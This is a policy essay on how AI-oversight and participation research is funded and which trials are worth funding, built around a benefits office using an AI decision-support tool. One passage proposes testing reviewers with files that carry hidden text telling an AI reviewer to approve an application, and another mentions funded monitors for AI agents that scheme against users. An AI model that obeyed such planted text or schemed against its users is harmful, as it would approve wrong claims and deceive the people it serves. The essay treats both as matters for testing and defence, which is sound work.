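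AISI has put more money into its Alignment Project, which awarded over £27 million in its first round. Alignment research asks how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says that these systems should remain under human oversight, but most of the work it describes is about the AI rather than the person overseeing it. One team is trying to make training results more predictable, and another is applying the economics of incentives to AI behaviour. A third, at the non-profit LawZero, wants to make a model's reasoning easier for people to inspect, which could eventually help a caseworker too.

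The project's future is uncertain. In a February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the government promised a second round that summer. AISI now says on its page *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

Technical safety research seems to get more money than research on overseers, but the available figures allow only a rough comparison. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported in 2025 that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another British public funder, was spending £59 million on one programme, Safeguarded AI. That is more than the combined budgets of RAI UK and BRAID, and only part of those budgets goes to oversight or participation. Transformer also estimated that Open Philanthropy,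 the largest charitable funder of technical safety research (and Transformer's own main funder), had given about $12 million to alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Here too, "oversight" mainly means technical methods.

### Who paid for one piece of oversight research

The acknowledgements in the 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues give a small sample of the field's funders. Ten of the 20 authors report support for their work, four of them from the German Research Foundation (DFG). Other public funders include the German research ministry, the EU, the Dutch Research Council (NWO), Research Ireland, the British Academy and two Singaporean bodies. The acknowledgements list no American funder, although at least four authors work at American universities.

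Only one of the named projects, a British Academy fellowship called "The Emerging Laws of Oversight", has "oversight" in its title. Most of the others concern related subjects, such as making computer systems understandable or using AI in the courts. A search of funders' records for "human oversight" would therefore miss much of the work that led to the framework. Participants brought the ideas together during a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, and most of them were already being paid to study related subjects.

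The acknowledgements suggest that European oversight research depends heavily on general science funding, although they do not give sums and ten authors from one paper cannot represent the field. This funding leaves researchers free to choose their questions, but nobody is responsible for ensuring that someone studies working overseers.

The EU's Horizon Europe programme, which runs until 2027, is more directive. Some of its calls require a contribution from the social sciences or humanities. A project on a benefits tool could meet that requirement by hiring a psychologist, without involving any caseworkers or claimants.

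### Money for oversight, participation or both

Most of these grants support either oversight or participation. AISI's clinical project is about oversight, while RAI UK's "Public Voices in AI" and many of the grants from TRAILS are about participation. In March 2026, TRAILS also made 11 awards of up to $25,000 to help communities influence AI (George Washington University's *TRAILS Announces Broader Impact Awards to Empower Trustworthy AI Leaders* (2026)).

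A few projects combine oversight and participation. In a policing project that RAI UK (2025) describes, researchers at Sheffield Hallam University worked with police specialists and consulted the public across the UK. They produced 12 principles of accountability, step-by-step guidance and a tool for assessing how a force uses AI. RAI UK also funds a project on "participatory harm auditing", which uses participation to check systems. Neither project is a trial that would show whether participation makes overseers better at catching errors.

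Funders can require participation, but that may not bring in the people AI systems affect. In its *BRAID Responsible AI Demonstrators* call, UKRI expected BRAID's largest projects to be co-designed with partners outside universities. Either a technology company or a claimants' group would meet that condition. RAI UK reports engaging with 236 companies and 37 non-governmental organisations. Researchers need to work with companies because they build and buy the systems, but companies also have staff who can attend meetings during working hours, and most claimants' groups do not.

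The location of funders matters too. Magana Arango and Shilton found that 52% of the participatory projects they reviewed were in North America or Europe, while seven were in Africa and six in Latin America. They searched only in English and Spanish, so the real imbalance may be smaller.

### What each kind of grant allows

The size and length of a grant limit what researchers can find out. British and American programmes offer very different amounts:

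| Kind of funding | Size | Length |
|---|---|---|
| RAI UK collaboration grant | About £18,000 on average | Short |
| TRAILS seed grant | $40,000 to $160,000 | Not stated |
| AISI seed grant | Up to £200,000 | 12 months |
| BRAID scoping project | £220,000 on average | 6 months |
| BRAID demonstrator | About £1.2 million on average | 3 years |
| RAI UK consortium | £2 million to £3.5 million | 4 years in one case |

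Suppose a researcher wins a 12-month grant to test a new screen in the benefits office. Agreeing on access and data protection takes four months. With 20 seeded errors a month, the researcher needs another six months to estimate what share of errors caseworkers catch with the old screen. That leaves only two months to test the new screen. A study of whether caseworkers become careless, or lose the ability to assess applications unaided, would take even longer.

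Small grants also leave little money for participants. Paying ten claimants £25 an hour for six three-hour evenings would cost £4,500, a quarter of an average RAI UK collaboration grant, excluding travel and childcare. These grants suit work that mostly needs researchers' time, such as comparing methods or preparing a larger application. Two NHS trusts are taking part in a project funded by one of these grants, on software that drafts clinical notes from conversations, so small grants can support research in real workplaces if the partners are already willing.

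Larger grants can pay for a comparison between offices, but the application process may exclude people. RAI UK's *Keystone Projects* (2023) call published full details of its consortium grants on 30 November and required an expression of interest by 15 December. A university with a research office can write one in 15 days, but a claimants' group that meets monthly might not have discussed the call by then. The researchers would probably choose the research question and ask claimants to join later.

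A *fellowship* pays for one person's time and can place them in an organisation that uses AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures* describes a £2.4 million fellowship scheme within BRAID, whose partners have included the BBC, Microsoft and Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate. A fellow who spends months in a benefits office might notice that caseworkers avoid overriding the AI system's marks on Fridays because the appeals desk is closed. But one person can rarely run a trial, and a fellow who depends on the host for access may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it.

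A research centre can build relationships with agencies and communities that outlast any one project. It can also pass money to groups that could not manage an NSF grant themselves, as TRAILS does with its community awards. But TRAILS expects its seed projects to attract larger outside grants, and one possible source of those grants, ReDDDoT, has closed.

A *challenge prize* pays whoever meets a target. It could work for a well-defined problem, such as designing an interface that helps people catch more errors in a shared set of test files without raising false alarms. It would work badly for participation, because claimants would have to contribute for months in the hope that their team won. AISI describes its Challenge Fund as offering grants of £50,000 to £200,000 per project, so it is not a challenge prize despite its name.

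With a *tender*, an agency commissions a study it has specified. This largely solves the access problem, since the benefits office would be inviting the researchers in, but it also lets the office decide what they may ask. An office that wants to know whether staff like the tool might not pay to find out how many wrong marks staff miss, and the contract may let it keep the findings private.

None of these arrangements guarantees any follow-up after a pilot. BRAID's ten scoping projects ended in mid-2024 and its three demonstrators began in January 2025, so even a team that won both grants would have had to keep its partners interested for about five months without funding. RAI UK estimates that its work has attracted at least £3 million in further funding. This money lets researchers continue, but it does not oblige the organisation that hosted a pilot to keep measuring errors or to fix the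 faults that participants found.

### Company money and independence

AI companies also pay for research, with varying degrees of control over it. One way is to contribute to a fund that somebody else runs. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, and Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation and project partner. AISI says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. This is a safeguard because a company cannot simply turn down a researcher whose results it might dislike.

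Companies can also set up their own funds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers, supports the AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 projects on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. One grantee is building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme against their users. The listed subjects do not include whether a customer's staff can catch the mistakes of an AI product already on sale.

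Companies have spent less on participation. In 2023, OpenAI offered ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways for the public to help decide what rules AI systems should follow. As with Anthropic's Polis exercise, the company decided what to do with the advice.

Funders can influence which questions researchers ask without interfering with the results. If companies pay for studies of future systems and nobody pays for studies of benefits offices, researchers who need jobs will learn to study future systems. Free computing has a similar effect, since it lowers the cost of research that needs a lot of computing but not of a study whose main expense is caseworkers' time. Good peer review of the proposals does not remove this influence.

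Companies have access to their own products in use, which outside researchers usually lack. Outsiders would need similar access to repeat Anthropic's test of approval prompts with programmers working on their own files.

Public money does not make research independent either. Some of the researchers who evaluated the Allegheny tool had helped build it, and an agency that has spent years on a system has reasons to hope it works. The funder matters less in judging a study than whether the researchers could choose what to measure, publish unfavorable results and let others check the data.

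## Which research is worth funding next, and how?

Several groups of experts have published research agendas since 2022. These list open questions, but a funder also needs to know which study would answer each question, how large it must be, and what people would do differently with the results.

### What the published agendas agree on

Four of these agendas have quite different origins. The US Air Force Research Laboratory asked for the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which is therefore mainly about military command. The National Academies sorted their research objectives into three periods over the following 15 years, but considered them all too important to rank fully. *Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges* (Ozmen Garibay, Winslow and colleagues, 2023) sets out the shared views of 26 experts on subjects from privacy to governance. Gaube and colleagues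 end their framework with open questions about oversight, including what to do when people cannot oversee a system meaningfully. Elmqvist and colleagues ask how local participation can work when one model serves many cultures.

All four sources want researchers to study an AI system together with the people who use it and the setting they use it in. They also expect systems or their uses to change after launch, so testing them once beforehand is not enough. Each asks for training, though for different people. The National Academies want military staff to practise with AI systems as a team, Gaube and colleagues want to train overseers, and Ozmen Garibay and colleagues focus on training developers. Elmqvist and colleagues want workers to learn about AI and developers to learn about the workers' jobs.

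This agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because many of these experts work in the fields that would receive the money. The agendas clearly support tests in real settings, long-term studies and better ways to correct systems already in use. The staggered start for co-design, the trial sizes and most of the grant terms proposed here are inferences from the evidence on oversight and participation, not published recommendations.

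### Testing overseers in live work

Controlled tests can be misleading. The National Academies cite an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons researchers discovered only in the field. Overseers who do well in a laboratory could likewise fail in an office where a payslip they need is in another department's database.

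Researchers could run a direct test in benefits offices that already use a decision support tool. They would randomly give half the caseworkers a new screen that shows the fact behind each mark, while the other half kept the old one. They would count how many seeded errors the caseworkers caught, and have experts recheck overrides to count false alarms. The same caseworkers would also do a laboratory version of the task. If their laboratory scores predicted how many errors they caught at work, later studies could use the cheaper laboratory task with more confidence.

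The National Academies also call for tests at and beyond the limits of an AI system's competence. In a benefits office, researchers could plant errors in an unfamiliar kind of application, such as one from someone who earns money through several delivery apps. Caseworkers who have learned the tool's usual faults may do much worse on these.

If the new screen reduced total errors, offices could ask for it the next time they bought a tool. If caseworkers caught few errors with either screen, regulators would have good reason to stop accepting "a caseworker checks every file" as a safeguard.

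### How large such a trial has to be

Suppose caseworkers catch 40% of wrong marks with the old screen and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 55%. The usual formula gives the number of wrong marks that each group of caseworkers must see:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.40)² ≈ 170.

The 1.96 limits the trial to a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size if it is real. The middle bracket reflects how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the improvement, detecting a rise half as large would take about four times as many wrong marks.

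If 5% of marks are wrong, each group has to review 3,400 files to see 170 wrong marks. Deliberately adding errors to raise the share to 20% would reduce that to 850 files.

These figures assume that every decision is independent. In reality, a careful caseworker catches many errors and a hurried one catches few, so 20 decisions by one person contain less information than 20 decisions by 20 people. To allow for this clustering, researchers multiply the sample by

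1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of wrong marks each caseworker sees and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. If each caseworker sees 20 wrong marks and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. Each group then needs about 490 wrong marks, or 25 caseworkers:

| Share of marks that are wrong | Files per group, ignoring clustering | Files per group, with 25 caseworkers |
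|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,400 | 10,000 |
| 20%, with seeded errors | 850 | 2,500 |

The value of 0.1 for ρ is a guess that a pilot would have to check. Giving each caseworker more files reduces the number of caseworkers needed, but with ρ at 0.1, each group needs more than 17 however many files they review. The trial could use fewer people if each one worked with both screens in a random order, but what they learned from the first screen might affect how they used the second.

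Seeding helps much less with measuring false alarms. At the tool's normal error rate, catching 55% of errors instead of 40% removes 7.5 errors per 1,000 files. If the new screen also led caseworkers to reverse 1.8% of right marks instead of 1%, it would add 7.6 errors and cancel out the gain. Detecting that rise with the same power would take about 3,400 right marks per group, even before allowing for clustering, and a group with 850 files would include only 680. A small trial could therefore show that caseworkers catch more errors without detecting that they also reverse more right marks.

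One office is unlikely to have 50 caseworkers to spare, so a convincing trial would probably need several offices and one of the larger grants.

### Following skills and outcomes for years

Few experiments show how people's use of AI changes over time. Berger and colleagues examined ten studies with feedback, and only three tracked this from case to case. Berger and colleagues also analysed three studies with data on each decision. When the cases contained useful clues, people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but otherwise they did not. That is encouraging, but a caseworker handles far more cases in a year than any of these participants saw.

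A two-year trial could randomly assign half the caseworkers to assess one file in ten before seeing the tool's mark, while the others always see the mark first. Every three months, researchers would test both how well caseworkers assess files unaided and how well they catch seeded errors, because the two skills may not decline together. New recruits should form a separate group because they may have no unaided skill to lose.

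Researchers would also follow a sample of applicants to check whether they eventually received the right payment. Some caseworkers might catch an average number of errors but prevent many problems by phoning people whose forms were unclear.

Two years is long enough for staff to leave and for the vendor to update the tool. Updates matter less because both groups would get each one at the same time. Departures are more troublesome if it is mainly the caseworkers who dislike working unaided who leave.

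If regular practice preserved both skills, deployers would have a specific, fairly cheap way to meet the AI Act's training requirement. If it preserved only unaided skill, it would still prepare an office for days when the tool was unavailable, but the office would need another way to keep its checks effective, such as rotating staff between tasks.

### Comparing the pair with each working alone

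Langer and colleagues report that participants in the Dagstuhl seminar proposed measuring how an AI system performs with and without oversight. Trials in working agencies, such as the one in Larimer County, often cannot include a condition in which the AI works without oversight.

A benefits office could make the comparison without letting the tool decide anything. The tool would record a mark for every file, but caseworkers would see the marks for only a random half. An expert panel would independently assess a sample from both halves. Researchers could then use the panel's answers to compare caseworkers alone, caseworkers with the tool, and the tool alone.

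The panel would need the notes of any phone calls to applicants, or it would count a well-informed override as a mistake. Child protection is harder to evaluate because a visit can change what happens to a child, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Researchers there would still have to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone.

Seminar participants also wanted studies to measure human effort. Checking 1,000 applications a month at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, which a small gain in accuracy may not justify.

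If caseworkers did just as well without the tool, the office could stop paying for it. If the tool alone made fewer harmful errors than caseworkers using it, the office should, as far as the law allows, move caseworkers from confirming marks to collecting missing facts and hearing appeals.

### Starting co-design at different times

Elmqvist and colleagues describe how quality inspectors at LEGO helped design an AI system for measuring bricks. Workshops revealed that many errors came from measuring nearly symmetrical objects, so the researchers concentrated on recognising those. The inspectors also rejected augmented reality glasses in favour of an ordinary display. Participation clearly influenced the design, but this was a single project with nothing to compare it to.

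Several sites could provide a comparison group by starting co-design at different times. Suppose 12 benefits offices agree to try it, and researchers draw lots to decide the order. They measure all 12 for six months, then three offices begin, and three more join every six months. For most of the 30-month trial, some offices are using co-design while others are waiting, so researchers can compare offices with each other as well as with their own past. Statisticians call this a *stepped-wedge trial*. Managers and claimants should be more willing to take part because every office eventually uses co-design.

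Researchers should mainly measure outcomes for applicants, such as correct payments, because these can still be measured if an office decides to drop its tool, as it may. They should also count the errors that caseworkers catch and record what participants asked for and whether they got it.

With twelve offices, the trial can detect only a large effect. Improvements may also spread between offices. If claimants at one office persuade the vendor to fix its treatment of seasonal workers, the next update may bring the fix to offices that are still waiting, which would make co-design look less useful than it was. It would be better to let the fix spread and record where it came from than to hold it back and let applicants suffer from a known fault for the sake of the trial.

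Co-design also brings money and attention, which might help on their own. A larger trial could test this by giving some offices the same budget for professional usability testing instead. If co-design led to more correct payments than usability testing, governments could require it when they buy such tools. If the results were the same, the case for co-design would rest on people's right to be heard, and organisers could choose methods with that in mind.

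### Teams of overseers, with help from AI

A second reviewer can improve decisions or make them worse, depending on how the office combines two opinions. Suppose two caseworkers each catch 60% of the tool's 50 wrong marks and reverse 10% of its 950 right ones, and they make their mistakes independently:

| Rule for reversing a mark | Errors caught | Errors created | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
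| One caseworker decides | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| Either of two can reverse it | 42 | about 180 | about 190 |
| Both must agree to reverse it | 18 | 9 or 10 | about 42 |

Only the last rule does better than the tool alone, even though it catches the fewest errors. But colleagues who have the same training and see the same screen will probably make many of the same mistakes, which would remove much of the benefit.

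A trial should therefore measure how far reviewers' mistakes overlap. It could compare one caseworker who has 15 minutes per file, two who each have half that time, and one who spends the same total time on files picked out by an AI reviewer. Total staff time should be equal so that no arrangement has an unfair advantage.

Gaube and colleagues warn that attackers may target the oversight arrangement itself. Researchers should therefore design some test files to deceive it, for instance with hidden text that tells the AI reviewer to approve the application. They could also make the AI reviewer fail during a simulation and measure how long people take to notice.

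An office could act directly on results reported as harmful errors prevented per hour of staff time. Researchers might find that no team can keep up with several interacting AI systems. Gaube and colleagues think real-time oversight may be infeasible in such cases, and that these systems may also need limits set before use.

### From repeated reports to repairs

Repairing a fault in the tool can help every applicant it affects, while overriding a decision helps only one. Suppose eight of the tool's 50 monthly errors come from a fault that affects seasonal workers. Caseworkers who catch 60% of these errors prevent about 58 wrong decisions a year. If their reports also lead the vendor to repair the fault after three months, the total for that year rises to about 86, and nobody has to keep checking for it.

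It may be difficult to get a faulty AI system repaired. Gaube and colleagues point out that a fault can come from the data, the model or a supplier further up the chain, so overseers need to know who built and maintains each part. The National Academies suggest that users and supervisors record an AI system's errors and unexpected behaviour in a central repository, which the organisation would analyse regularly. They also want the Air Force to have staff who maintain AI systems, as it does for aircraft.

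Researchers could test whether a better reporting route leads to more repairs. When caseworkers reported a new kind of fault, the researchers would randomly send it either to the vendor's usual help desk or to a named engineer who had to reply within two weeks. They would measure how long each repair took, how many applicants the fault affected in the meantime and whether the repair created new errors elsewhere. Faults that could cause serious harm should always go to the engineer.

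If the named engineer made a difference, offices could require one in their contracts. If the vendor repaired few faults by either route, offices would need stronger powers, such as the right to withhold payment.

### Terms that would make these studies possible

This trial of reporting routes would probably be the cheapest of the six studies because it relies mostly on records the office and vendor could already keep. A funder with more money could combine the test of a new screen with the comparison of people and tool alone, since both need the same offices and expert panel.

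Either way, researchers need access to systems in use. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues note that companies such as Google and Amazon regularly experiment on their own users, while academics generally can't and often run one-off studies of students or online workers instead. They want funders to support shared systems with stable communities of willing users. One of their examples is MovieLens, a film recommender run for research since 1997. A network of benefits offices could do something similar, with the funder paying once to set up secure records, consent procedures and ethical review that successive teams could use. For a single project, the funder could hold back most of the money until the office had agreed in writing to share its records and allow seeded errors.

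Budgets should include money to pay claimants for their time and employers for replacement staff. Lack of resources limited participation in all five projects that Elmqvist and colleagues describe, and at LEGO a shortage of workers made it hard to release people for workshops. Without replacement staff, caseworkers who attend a workshop still have to do the work they missed. Some benefit systems may count payments to claimants as income, so the office should settle this before anyone accepts one.

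Funders usually want a research question in the application, which forces researchers to choose one before they have worked with the people affected. A two-stage grant would avoid this. For the first six months, it would pay caseworkers and claimants to help choose the problem, and the funder would reserve money for the teams that found a good one. The funder should also let teams conclude that the problem needs no AI. Some first-stage grants would lead nowhere, but they would cost far less than a three-year project on the wrong problem.

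Grants should also require researchers to publish null results, meaning those that show no clear effect. An office that has just bought a tool may not want a disappointing result published. Researchers could register their main measures before collecting data and receive the last payment only after they publish. The office could check the paper for personal data but could not veto publication. Some offices might refuse to take part on these terms, so researchers could offer not to name them.

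Finally, funders could pay for shared sets of test files, so that results from different studies can be compared. Berger and colleagues ask researchers to report standard measures and share data on each decision, and the Dagstuhl group planned software to make oversight testable. The choice of measures needs care. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues recall that research on recommendation systems came to focus on how accurately a system predicted users' ratings, because this was easy to calculate. The measure counted errors on items users would never see as heavily as errors in the top suggestions, and the highly accurate systems that resulted never proved practical.

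A test that counted only the errors reviewers caught would have a similar flaw, so studies should also report false alarms and how long reviews took. Claimants should help decide how much weight each kind of error gets. The test files should be realistic but invented, to protect applicants' privacy. Whoever maintains them should keep some secret, or vendors could train their tools on the test.

### Is the money better spent on more reliable AI?

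A single office may well benefit more from a more accurate tool than from better oversight. Halving the benefits tool's error rate would prevent 25 errors a month, while helping caseworkers catch 55% of errors instead of 40% would prevent seven or eight. If the vendor can fix a fault, designing a better screen for spotting it is a poor use of money.

Additional public money seems likely to make more difference in research on the people who oversee AI systems than in technical research on the systems themselves, though nobody has measured the return on either. Companies already have commercial reasons to make their systems more accurate, but a vendor gains little from showing that its customers' staff miss its system's mistakes. Technical safety research also seems to receive more funding than research on overseers.

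The two kinds of work also depend on each other. An office cannot know how reliable its tool is until somebody checks the outputs, and developers learn what to repair when overseers report problems well. If the research showed that case-by-case checking achieved nothing, the office could put those 250 hours a month to better use.

### Will people soon add nothing?

In 2022, a National Academies committee expected AI to remain inadequate in most novel situations for the foreseeable future, so people would still have to do substantial parts of some tasks. That forecast is now weak support for funding oversight, because the committee wrote it before the current generation of language models and listed natural language processing among AI's weaknesses.

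A better reason to expect people to remain useful is that they can sometimes find out things the system doesn't know, and some decisions depend on values. A trial that also tests the AI alone would show which tasks no longer benefit from a person's check, and repeating the trial would show when that changes.

Because AI is progressing rapidly, a three-year trial of how one model should word its explanations could be out of date before it ends. Funders should prefer questions that will outlast a particular model, such as how much time overseers need or how their reports lead to repairs. Long trials could keep the same offices and measures while the tool changes, and add new test files as old ones become too easy.

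### Is participation too slow?

Elmqvist and colleagues argue that early participation saved money in several of their projects. Working with teachers prevented resistance to an educational tool, and consulting Wikipedia's editors avoided building automation they did not want. A company that made weather forecasts for farmers avoided expensive changes of direction by holding workshops. These savings are plausible, but they are the researchers' own assessment, and nobody ran the same projects without participation. In Amsterdam, following the Participation Council's advice would have ended Smart Check 20 months sooner, although the city stopped it partly because of tests it had not yet run when the council gave that advice.

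Participation can also take less time than a full co-design project. The forecasting company put a farmer on its advisory board, and the LEGO researchers built a tool for remote co-design when the pandemic stopped visits. Elmqvist and colleagues recommend matching the intensity of participation to an organisation's resources. If a model changes every few months, claimants could spend their time on test cases and rules for stopping the tool, which would remain useful after each update.

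Sometimes an office cannot wait, for instance because its old software is failing and payments are late. It could then buy a tool under a short contract and set a date, perhaps three months later, for caseworkers and claimants to review the results. The contract would need to let the office leave without a penalty if the reviewers advised it to stop using the tool.
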